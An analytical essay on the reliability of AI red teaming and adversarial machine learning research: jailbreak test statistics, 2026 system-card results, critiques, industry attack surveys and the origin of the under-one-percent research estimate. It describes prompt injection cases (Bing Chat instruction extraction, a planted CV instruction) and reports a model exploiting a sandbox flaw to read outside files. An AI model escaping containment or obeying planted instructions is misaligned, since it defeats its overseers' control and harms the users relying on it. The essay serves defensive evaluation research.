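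*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 attempts produce no failures, the developer can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 100 attempts, but not that it is safe. A model that fails once in 200 attempts would still pass this test 22 percent of the time, and would fail about 5,000 times in a million similar conversations. To establish a failure rate below one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million attempts without a failure.

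This conclusion assumes that the grader catches every failure. The HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 answers that the human labeller had marked as successful attacks. If a grader misses failures at that rate, 300 attempts with no detected failures only put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.8 percent. The conclusion also assumes that the attempts are independent. The developer may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one question than from a single attempt.

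Testers assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and this is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Perez and colleagues say that finding no failures is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". In their experiment, the failure rate depended on the questions. The chatbot failed on 3.7 percent of the first set, so a tester who tried 20 of them would have had a 47 percent chance of seeing no failures. The "invisible" questions made the same chatbot fail more than 40 percent of the time.

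A real attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed.

### What companies reported in 2026

Developers now describe their tests in system cards, documents they publish with a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes jailbreak testing by the company's staff and outsiders. OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

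OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can easily increase refusals if it is willing to frustrate users, as with Anthropic's evasive rejection-sampling models in 2022. But OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones, in a comparison that used difficult requests from real use and human red teaming.

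Anthropic reported a similar improvement for Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic had its own staff and outsiders attack this safeguard, and SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that more than 1,000 hours of red teaming produced only a handful of successful jailbreaks. In a separate automated test, the attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try something else whenever the model blocked it. It succeeded 5.4 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 percent of the time against Opus 4.8.

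Anthropic pointed out that most of the tasks in the automated test were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. This is good evidence that the safeguards made attacks harder, but it doesn't give a failure rate for determined attackers, partly because a thousand hours of work can't be converted into a number of independent attempts. Anthropic's 5.4 percent and OpenAI's 8.5 percent aren't comparable, since the companies used different tasks, attackers and graders.

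Some tests now involve models that act on their own, where the failure may be an action rather than an answer. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity. For agents that read web pages or email, another of Anthropic's cards has separate sections on prompt injection tests by an external red team, on attackers who adapt to the defences, and on a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

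Public competitions have also become better funded. The company Gray Swan ran one on AI agents with a prize pool of $171,800, which it called the largest AI red-teaming challenge to date. The main sponsor was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute also helped calibrate the automated grading and reviewed every appeal by hand, and its US counterpart co-judged. This solved part of the grading problem, because the companies whose models were under attack didn't make the final decision on which attacks had succeeded.

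### Government testers and the law

The same government institutes also test products directly. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. According to brainai-pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarizes an OpenAI statement, the centre built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws. The British institute also worked with OpenAI, under what the company describes as voluntary partnerships, and their joint work included attacks on the safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reports that the British institute tested Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

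President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and told federal agencies to write guidelines for it. Its definition of red teaming covered harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse, which is much broader than the term's usual meaning in computer security. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The article calls for methods that reflect the state of the art, but it sets no minimum number of attempts and no pass mark, so two companies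 could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

Srivastava and colleagues expect the duty to change the paperwork most, with companies having to show which attacks they tried, what they fixed, and that the fixes still work in later versions. Srivastava and colleagues work for Infosys, a technology services company, and wrote their advice for businesses preparing for audits. Still, such records would address one of the main complaints about red teaming.

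### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues made that complaint and others after examining six exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises covered Gopher, GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat, two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. Their organisers disagreed about what red teaming was for, who should do it and what to report, and they published examples of the failures they found for only three of the six. Problems turned up in all six exercises, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed anything. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people without protecting them.

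Critics see a conflict of interest in companies red teaming their own models before release. A company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release. Outside testers might recommend it, but they usually have no power to block the release themselves.

The most persuasive reply is that a search for flaws can be useful without being consistent. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent are a clear later example, with a specific weakness, a measured success rate and a fix. On this view, the fact that no model was withheld proves little, because developers red team mainly to find flaws they can repair before release.

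That reply is sound only if the fixes keep working, and the published evidence on this has improved somewhat. OpenAI and Anthropic now compare new models with older ones on the same attacks, so readers can see whether results have changed. But the companies choose the tests and do most of the grading, and Wan and colleagues found no common standard for success in the papers they collected in June 2025, about 17 months after the criticism appeared. The organisers of the DEF CON exercise had similarly objected that a developer testing its own product in private also decides what it has to prove.

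Companies can reasonably defend secrecy by arguing that publishing a working attack helps attackers. Feffer and colleagues accept this for the attacks themselves, but argue that a company could still disclose what the testing cost and which risks nobody had examined. Disclosing either seems unlikely to help an attacker much. Ganguli and colleagues weighed the same risk in 2022 and published their whole dataset, though they thought most organisations had strong reasons not to.

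Feffer and colleagues also make a weaker criticism, that researchers put too much of their effort into harms that people disagree about. They found that 69 of the 104 papers dealt only with such harms, which include hate speech, and 19 only with harms that everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. But they put requests for bomb-making instructions in the disputed group, partly because the information is easy to find elsewhere. Researchers often use such requests simply to check whether a jailbreak works, and a method that gets past the refusal for one forbidden subject may well get past it for others, so a trivial example can reveal a serious weakness.

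The criticism is therefore right that red teaming cannot prove a model is safe, but it is a much less convincing argument against using red teaming to find flaws.

### How much of this a count of papers can find

Research on red teaming has clearly grown since 2022, but the yearly counts in the review by Srivastava and colleagues don't show by how much. The review lists 376 papers for 2022, 569 for 2023, 2,043 for 2024 and 1,352 for 2025, which they describe as roughly a threefold increase. These counts add up to 4,340, exactly the number of records they kept from five databases after limiting each to its top results. They kept only 843 of the 1.25 million records that Google Scholar returned. A different cut-off could have given a different trend, so neither the rise through 2024 nor the fall in 2025 shows how the amount of research changed.

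The search was also far too broad. A paper qualified if its abstract contained any one of about twenty terms, including "automated" and "algorithmic", so a paper on automated crop monitoring could have matched. But the review left out arXiv, where much of this research first appears. Wan and colleagues searched more narrowly, for "red teaming" together with "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline", and found 76 relevant papers from the main venues. They warn that this search misses preprints, company reports and jailbreak studies that use other words. The share of red-teaming papers among all papers at the same conferences each year would be a better guide to growth.

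Any such count would cover only part of the work. Academic studies of new attacks and grading methods mostly appear as papers, but tests of commercial products often don't. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, and the full set of attacks was released for only one. Even when a company does publish, whether the work is counted depends on the format. OpenAI put its technical report on GPT-4 on arXiv, where a count of preprints could find it, but published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on its own website.

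## Surveys of companies: whether researchers study the attacks that happen

Much of this research assumes attackers who know the model's parameters or can query it thousands of times, and who use gradients to find the most damaging change. Critics, including Musser and colleagues in their 2023 workshop report, object that real attackers rarely work this way, so the field spends much of its effort on attacks that seldom happen. Surveys of people who build machine learning systems provide some evidence, but each covered a different topic: which attacks people feared, which ones they had seen, or how much access an outsider would have.

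### Which attacks companies feared

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. All 28 called the security of their AI systems important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried mainly about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

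The interviewers then asked which attack on a list would harm the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Only two chose adversarial examples, despite the amount of research on them. Nobody chose physical attacks like the altered stop sign, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones. The published answers add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack, so the exact numbers are slightly unreliable. They are also weak evidence of the real threats, since only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of the field.

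### Which attacks practitioners had seen

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3 percent) said yes and had the chance to describe it.

| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
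| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

One evasion report involved job seekers who flooded a system with applications to find out what worked. The other two involved self-driving cars that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

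The survey probably missed some attacks. When asked later about membership inference, one participant described users who tested different comments to see what would trigger the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they had learned. That is a black-box evasion attack carried out by hand, but it isn't among the three attacks in the table.

Some participants may also have misunderstood the questions. To check for this, the researchers included a made-up attack in which altered training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some reported high concern about it. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through the researchers' contacts and online communities, so 17.3 percent is not a reliable estimate for the industry.

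### How much access an outsider has

Practitioners can probably describe their own systems more reliably than they can recognise attacks. In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could see or change in their systems, and compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks require.

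| Attack | What the attacker needs | Share of respondents whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, white-box | The model itself, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | A way to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | A way to submit inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
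| Backdoor | Access to the training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Attribute inference (learning general facts about the training data) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

These shares are slightly too low because they count people who skipped a question as reporting no access. Even so, the white-box attacker that so many image studies assume is rare in this sample. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access.

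They found a similar mismatch in the number of queries. Most of the black-box evasion studies they considered needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of respondents set a limit in that range. Companies tended to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The mismatch matters less than these figures suggest, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. In total, 24 percent of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries.

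The criticism of poisoning research is more convincing. Of 16 poisoning studies in an earlier review, 13 altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data and the other three altered more. Few attackers could control that much of a company's data. But many companies get some of their data from public sources, where an attacker may be able to plant a smaller amount. The researchers estimate that an attack that requires altering 5 percent of the data could affect about 40 percent of the models in the sample.

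The white-box figure may also understate the risk. Nearly half of the respondents started with someone else's model and trained it further on their own data. An attacker who can get the same starting model could use it as a substitute when developing attacks.

The survey provides little information about products built on language models. It ran from April to July 2023, and the researchers did not give the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

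A more recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. But the researchers ran six statistical tests on this sample, and only one result, for a background in privacy, would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. In the academic half of the study, students tried two hacking exercises and found them engaging, which isn't evidence about whether researchers study realistic attacks.

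### What phishers did to a working detector

The best-known version of the objection is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and other researchers from universities and industry. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. According to Apruzzese and colleagues' conference slides, most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked for signs of deliberate evasion in a small subset of the rest.

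Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reprint the results for 100 phishing pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and left out the company's name altogether on 16, all of which anyone with an image editor could do.

But this sample can't show that nobody uses gradients. The researchers had to guess each phisher's intentions from the finished page. More importantly, they looked at pages the detector was uncertain about. A good gradient attack makes a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits, so the detector would have passed such a page as legitimate without sending it to an expert. The researchers are more cautious in the slides than in the title. They ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot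 prove it (yet)."

There are other reasons to think simple methods are often enough. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries, respectively. Query attacks are also harder against real systems than in the laboratory. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques, and its response isn't immediate. A spammer has to get past every layer and can't easily tell which one blocked a message.

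Research on adversarial machine learning mostly studies deep learning and seldom measures what an attack costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Three gave any cost in money, and none measured the cost of the attacker's own work.

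Phishing pages also have to fool people. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of legitimate and phishing pages and asked which were which. The researchers had made some of the phishing pages themselves, using four kinds of change to get past a detector they had trained. Three of the four kinds fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing pages, but people noticed the fourth, which was adding typing errors. People also recognised the real evasive pages from 2022 more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so the changes that helped those pages evade the detector seem to have made them less convincing. However, the participants knew they were looking for phishing and would probably be less careful in everyday life.

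*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders can't normally query the model or see its gradients. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for evidence that real intruders don't use gradients.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

If most real attacks are simple, a company may do better to change the system around the model than to make the model itself robust, as Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*.

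Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. The overall error rates are then

ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*

robust model: 1 − *A* + *z*

If all errors are equally harmful, the two models are equally good when *z* = *pA*. If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to do as well, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points.

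Both assumptions favour the robust model, and real robust models do worse. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and classified only 45.8 percent of attacked inputs correctly. With those figures, the robust model is more accurate overall only if more than about 15 percent of all inputs are attacks.

The result changes if attacks do more damage than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that wrongly approves a loan. An honest borrower may repay part of it or be taken to court, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. With the CIFAR-10 figures and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, robustness is worthwhile if a successful attack costs more than about 17 times as much as an ordinary error. That seems plausible for a bank but not for most companies.

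Training the robust model also takes more computation. Raff and colleagues put this at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount and cite Mądry and colleagues, but the seven-step version of that method takes only about eight times as much per update. Raff and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the higher figure, because the loss of accuracy alone often outweighs the benefit of robustness.

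The best example Raff and colleagues give of an alternative comes from a fraud against the Chinese tax authorities. A government system used facial recognition to verify people who submitted invoices. Criminals stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces move as the system required, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that the tax office could have used fingerprints or, better, required people to register in person and given each a cryptographic key. Stolen photographs would then have been useless without the key. A model trained to resist small pixel changes would probably still have been fooled, because the videos showed the right faces.

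Their other suggestions include limiting who can query a model, retraining it regularly so that old attacks stop working, and having experts check a random sample of its decisions. The expert checks also give a company the estimate of *p* it needs for the calculation.

Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models in some situations. One example is Cylance, an antivirus program that combined machine learning with a list of features typical of harmless files. Researchers worked out the list from the product and found that adding strings from it to malware made the program classify the malware as harmless. Lowd and Meek had described this method, the good word attack, about 15 years earlier. The company couldn't hide the model because it ran on customers' computers, and the fix reportedly included making the model more robust. Raff and colleagues also advise governments, banks and companies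 that supply models to others to consider robustness.

Their weakest claim is that poisoning is unrealistic for the average company, with a probability close to zero. They say this estimate is their own judgement. The incident at VirusTotal and the sabotaged labels in the 2022 survey suggest that poisoning happens, though perhaps not often.

### What the incident records contain

Raff and colleagues took most of their eight cases from MITRE ATLAS, a non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue includes both crimes and demonstrations by researchers. By their account, only the tax fraud was clearly the work of criminals. Three of the others were academic experiments, and two were flaws that outsiders found and reported to the company. In another case, an exposed database of faces and code could have helped attackers, but nobody had shown that it did. In the last, Google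 said that Microsoft's search engine had copied its results, which Microsoft disputed.

The selection may have made real attacks look rarer than they are. Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as the one in which users taught Tay to be racist. If real attackers mostly work by hand, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, this rule excludes the most common kind of attack.

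Some of the better-documented cases match the standard attack types as follows.

| Case | Attack type | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tax fraud | Evasion, black-box | Criminals |
| VirusTotal, misclassified ransomware | Poisoning | Unknown |
| Sabotaged labels in the 2022 survey | Poisoning | A partner company's employees |
| Cylance antivirus | Evasion, white-box | Researchers |
| Proofpoint email filter | Model extraction, then evasion | Researchers |
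| Bing Chat's hidden instructions, 2023 | Prompt injection | A user |

All of these cases predate 2025. More recent findings come mainly from testers. In 2025, for example, the US government's AI centre found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Such findings show that a product was vulnerable, but not whether criminals were exploiting it.

### Why researchers study attacks that few people use

One defence of worst-case research is that it finds flaws before criminals do. In the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, for example, researchers reported the flaws to the companies. Another example is the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which was showing more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. Miao and colleagues (2023) found that an evasion technique designed for an older version still worked on one of the detector's two current classifiers, though a phishing page has to get past both.

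Gradients can also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could find without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about its own attack, which uses gradients to choose promising changes to a file. An attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the ones that help. This would take longer, and the study assumes it would work but doesn't test this. But Graham-Cumming used much the same method in 2004 to find words that beat a spam filter.

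Another defence is that most incidents go unreported. Companies have little reason to publicise them, and a successful evasion attack may go unnoticed because the system records the input as normal. Nine of the 24 people who had seen a circumvention gave too little detail to classify it. These gaps are a good reason not to treat the short list of known cases as complete, but they aren't evidence that the missing cases involve sophisticated attacks. The cases that practitioners did describe were mostly crude.

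Raff and colleagues also defend the research as science, whether or not anyone uses the attacks. That defense doesn't justify presenting every study of tiny pixel changes as a contribution to security.

### Language models that read untrusted text

Language models have weakened the objection because attackers can often target them with plain language. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from 2023, in which people extracted the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, ranks prompt injection first among risks for applications built on language models.

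The same paper reports that the company Swept AI found agents already in commercial use that would list the tools they could operate and demonstrate them after a single prompt. This finding came from Swept AI's own tests, so it is evidence of weak products rather than of attacks by criminals. Still, a one-prompt attack is compatible with the access that companies often give outsiders, even when they allow fewer than 100 queries.

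Indirect prompt injection doesn't require direct access to the model. In a hiring system, for example, an applicant could put instructions in a CV. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a study of such systems, points out that an instruction to waive a required qualification and shortlist a candidate is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator, but a valid exception if it comes from an authorised administrator. A threat model therefore has to specify who may give which instructions, and a defence based only on the text can't tell the two cases apart.

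## The estimate of less than one percent: how it was made and what it counted

In the April 2023 workshop report that criticised the field for studying unrealistic attacks, Musser and colleagues also wrote that, by some counts, adversarial machine learning makes up less than 1 percent of all academic AI research. The only count they cite is Toner and Acharya's, published in February 2022, which counted AI safety papers.

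Musser and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote that AI safety is broader than AI security, and that the count may have missed some security topics related to confidentiality, such as membership inference. But shortly afterwards they repeat the claim without the endnote or the words "by some counts", and describe the field as "only a very small amount of AI research generally". Whether they were right depends on what Toner and Acharya counted.

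### From 42 clusters to eight

Toner and Acharya wanted to see how safety research was developing within AI research as a whole. They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into research clusters. The papers come from six sources, including arXiv and the Chinese database CNKI.

They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, whether or not someone causes the failure. In reward learning, a system learns its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of having a programmer specify it.

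The count took four steps.

1. They drew up keywords from three overviews of AI safety. The ten for robustness included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning", "machine learning security" and "error correction". They left out terms that are common throughout machine learning, such as "distributional shift".
2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
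3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, choosing the most cited papers, those most closely linked to the rest of the cluster, and any reviews. They removed clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction (which "error correction" had probably brought in) and electronic health records. This left 13.
4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each of the 13 and estimated what share was relevant. They dropped clusters below 40 percent, which left eight.

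The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. Toner and Acharya compared these with all the clusters in which more than half of the papers were about AI, nearly 2,000 clusters with over 1.9 million papers. They concluded that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent of AI research overall".

Three of the eight clusters were about robustness.

| Contents of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to robustness | Relevant papers |
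|---|---|---|---|
| Almost exclusively adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | about 4,230 |
| Adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors, with some uses of AI in cybersecurity | 967 | 82% | about 790 |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems, with some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% | about 620 |

The 40 percent cut-off did not exclude any robustness clusters, because all three on the shortlist were far above it. The five clusters that Toner and Acharya dropped at that stage were all candidates for interpretability, and contained only about 530 relevant papers between them. The earlier steps could have had a larger effect, because Toner and Acharya rejected 29 clusters in those steps after reading only titles.

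### The arithmetic

All eight safety clusters together come to

15,197 / 1,900,000 ≈ 0.80%

The three robustness clusters alone come to

6,154 / 1,900,000 ≈ 0.32%

Counting only the papers estimated to be relevant gives

(4,406 × 0.96 + 967 × 0.82 + 781 × 0.79) / 1,900,000 ≈ 5,640 / 1,900,000 ≈ 0.30%

About 60 percent of the papers counted in the estimate of less than one percent are in clusters on interpretability or reward learning. The largest reward-learning cluster, with 2,252 papers, is mostly about robots that learn by watching demonstrations. Toner and Acharya called including such work borderline. Without that cluster, the share for safety falls from 0.80 to 0.68 percent.

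Sampling error hardly affects the result for robustness. Toner and Acharya chose their samples so that each relevance estimate would be within 10 percentage points of the true value, with 95 percent confidence. The share would be 0.26 percent if all three estimates were 10 points too high, and 0.32 percent if they were all 10 points too low, with the corrected values capped at 100 percent.

The denominator is much less certain. A cluster counted as AI if more than half of its papers were about AI, so the 1.9 million include many papers on other subjects. In the most extreme case, only slightly more than 950,000 of them would be about AI. The relevant robustness papers would then make up 0.59 percent of AI research, and the relevant papers from all eight safety clusters about 1.3 percent. The estimate of less than 1 percent is therefore more reliable for robustness research than for AI safety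 as a whole, which is what Toner and Acharya proposed it for.

The denominator also leaves out AI papers in clusters mainly about something else, such as medicine, and including them would lower the share. Schoeberl and colleagues later tested four rules for identifying AI papers. Using two of them, they found 2.7 million AI papers in CSET's corpus, which would put robustness nearer 0.2 percent if the periods are comparable.

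Musser and colleagues used "AI" to mean machine learning, but the AI clusters may include work that involves no machine learning. Leaving that work out would raise the share again.

### What the count left out and what it wrongly included

Privacy attacks are the most obvious gap, because none of the keywords refers to membership inference, model extraction or the protection of training data. A paper on these subjects was counted only if its citations placed it in one of the eight clusters.

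The method also leaves out attack papers scattered across clusters on other subjects. Suppose a cluster has 3,000 papers on speech recognition, and 120 of them are about fooling speech recognition systems. Even if all 120 use the keywords, they make up only 4 percent of the cluster, so the cluster doesn't become a candidate and the method counts none of them. Toner and Acharya thought it likely that "plenty of other relevant papers" were in clusters that didn't meet their criteria.

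Toner and Acharya found an example of this within AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a much-cited 2016 paper that turned general worries about AI into specific technical problems, was in a cluster on the future of AI, along with Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Less than half of that cluster was about AI, so it failed the test. They described the cluster separately in an appendix and left it out of the 15,197.

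These gaps would have to be very large to push adversarial machine learning above one percent of the 1.9 million papers, or 19,000. The robustness clusters contained about 5,640 relevant papers, so Toner and Acharya would have had to miss about 13,400, more than twice as many as they found. That seems unlikely for the literature up to 2021, because their keywords covered adversarial examples, then the most popular subject, quite well. It isn't impossible, though, because they did not estimate the size of the privacy literature.

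Some papers in the count don't belong to adversarial machine learning. Toner and Acharya judged relevance to robustness, which also covers accidental failures. The testing and verification cluster probably contains many papers on such failures, and leaving out the whole cluster reduces the share from 0.30 to 0.26 percent. The cluster on poisoning and backdoors also includes some research on using AI to protect computer networks, rather than protecting AI itself. The keyword "adversarial learning" may also have picked up papers on generative adversarial networks, but reading the titles should have excluded any cluster devoted to them.

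The choice of keywords also probably made the count exaggerate how heavily research on attacks concentrates on adversarial examples. Musser and colleagues cite the count as evidence of this concentration, and about three quarters of the relevant robustness papers were in the cluster devoted to adversarial examples. But "adversarial example" was a keyword, while "data poisoning", "backdoor" and "membership inference" were not, so the search was more likely to find work on adversarial examples. The concentration is probably still real, given how easy such research was to start.

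Language was less of a problem, since Toner and Acharya found no further clusters when they repeated some searches with Chinese translations of their keywords. They suggest that Chinese researchers either published this work in English or cited enough English papers to end up in the same clusters.

### A young field divided by an old one

Toner and Acharya found almost no papers from before 2014 in the robustness clusters. The number grew slowly from about 2015 and much faster from around 2017. American and Chinese output both rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020, and the United States was still clearly ahead. The two most cited papers were by Szegedy and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues, and the Goodfellow paper already had more than 6,000 citations.

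The early research on spam filters is therefore largely missing. Deep learning researchers often overlooked it, so it may have ended up in clusters on spam or intrusion detection instead.

In 2021, the technology news site VentureBeat reported similar growth, from zero papers on adversarial machine learning submitted to arXiv in 2014 to around 1,100 in 2020. Zero can't be right, because Goodfellow and colleagues posted their paper there in December 2014.

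This growth matters because the 1.9 million AI papers go back much further. One of the most cited papers in the reward-learning clusters, for example, dates from 2000. The count therefore understates the field's share of current work. The share in a single year is

share in that year = 0.30% × *a* / *b*

where *a* is the fraction of the relevant robustness papers that appeared in that year, and *b* is the fraction of the AI papers that did. Suppose a third of the robustness papers but only a tenth of the AI papers appeared in 2020. The share for 2020 would then be

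0.30% × (1/3) / (1/10) = 1.0%

Adversarial machine learning began to grow rapidly in 2017, so it could plausibly have made up 0.3 percent of all AI papers ever published and about 1 percent of new ones, though both figures are invented. Musser and colleagues used the present tense, which suggests a share of current research, but the count they cited can't establish that share.

The data were also old by the time Musser and colleagues held their workshop in July 2022 and published their report in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Toner and Acharya had chosen their clusters before a major update to the Map of Science in August 2021, so the count includes none of the later research on jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming of language models.

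Nobody can repeat the count exactly on the public map, because the update rearranged the clusters. Toner and Acharya listed the closest match in the updated map for each original cluster, which allows only a rough check.

### From "safety" to "adversarial machine learning"

Toner and Acharya asked readers to treat their work as an initial, exploratory look. They wrote that safety research "may" be below 1 percent, and warned that their clusters included some work on other topics and left out some safety research.

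The claim almost immediately became one about AI security. On March 3, 2022, CSET sent the White House 15 recommendations for updating the government's strategic plan for AI research. In this submission, *RFI Response* (2022), CSET called AI security small and relatively neglected, and wrote that by some estimates less than 1 percent of AI research is "dedicated to security topics". Its only citation for these estimates is Toner and Acharya's count, which CSET itself had published the month before.

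The change matters because safety and security overlap only partly. For example, about a third of the papers in Toner and Acharya's eight clusters are in the two on interpretability, which is mostly unrelated to security.

A year later, Musser and colleagues replaced "security topics" with "adversarial machine learning". They made their points in the same order as CSET's submission, starting with the share of less than 1 percent, then criticising the emphasis on adversarial examples, and then objecting that researchers assume attackers with unrealistic access. Musser and three of the other contributors also worked at CSET, so the 2023 passage may well have developed from the earlier one.

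Musser and colleagues also changed "AI research" to "academic AI research". This limit is sensible if "academic" means published in the scholarly literature, since the corpus can't include work that companies keep private. But the estimate isn't limited to university research, because Toner and Acharya selected papers by subject and citations, regardless of where the researchers worked.

The estimate holds under all these changes because it is only an upper limit, and both 0.80 percent and 0.30 percent fall below it. The claim by Musser and colleagues was therefore probably correct for all AI papers up to about 2021, even though their source had not measured that share. It is much weaker as a description of current research, and later data from CSET point to a higher share.

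### Two statements from 2019

More than two years before Toner and Acharya's count, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, gave the same figure for funding. According to C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, he said at an intelligence conference on September 4, 2019, that less than 1 percent of funding for AI research and development was going to AI security.

Matheny described three main types of attack: adversarial examples, trojans (a form of poisoning) and model inversion, in which an attacker uses the finished model to recover information about its training data. Matheny therefore counted privacy attacks as part of AI security, but Toner and Acharya's keywords did not cover them.

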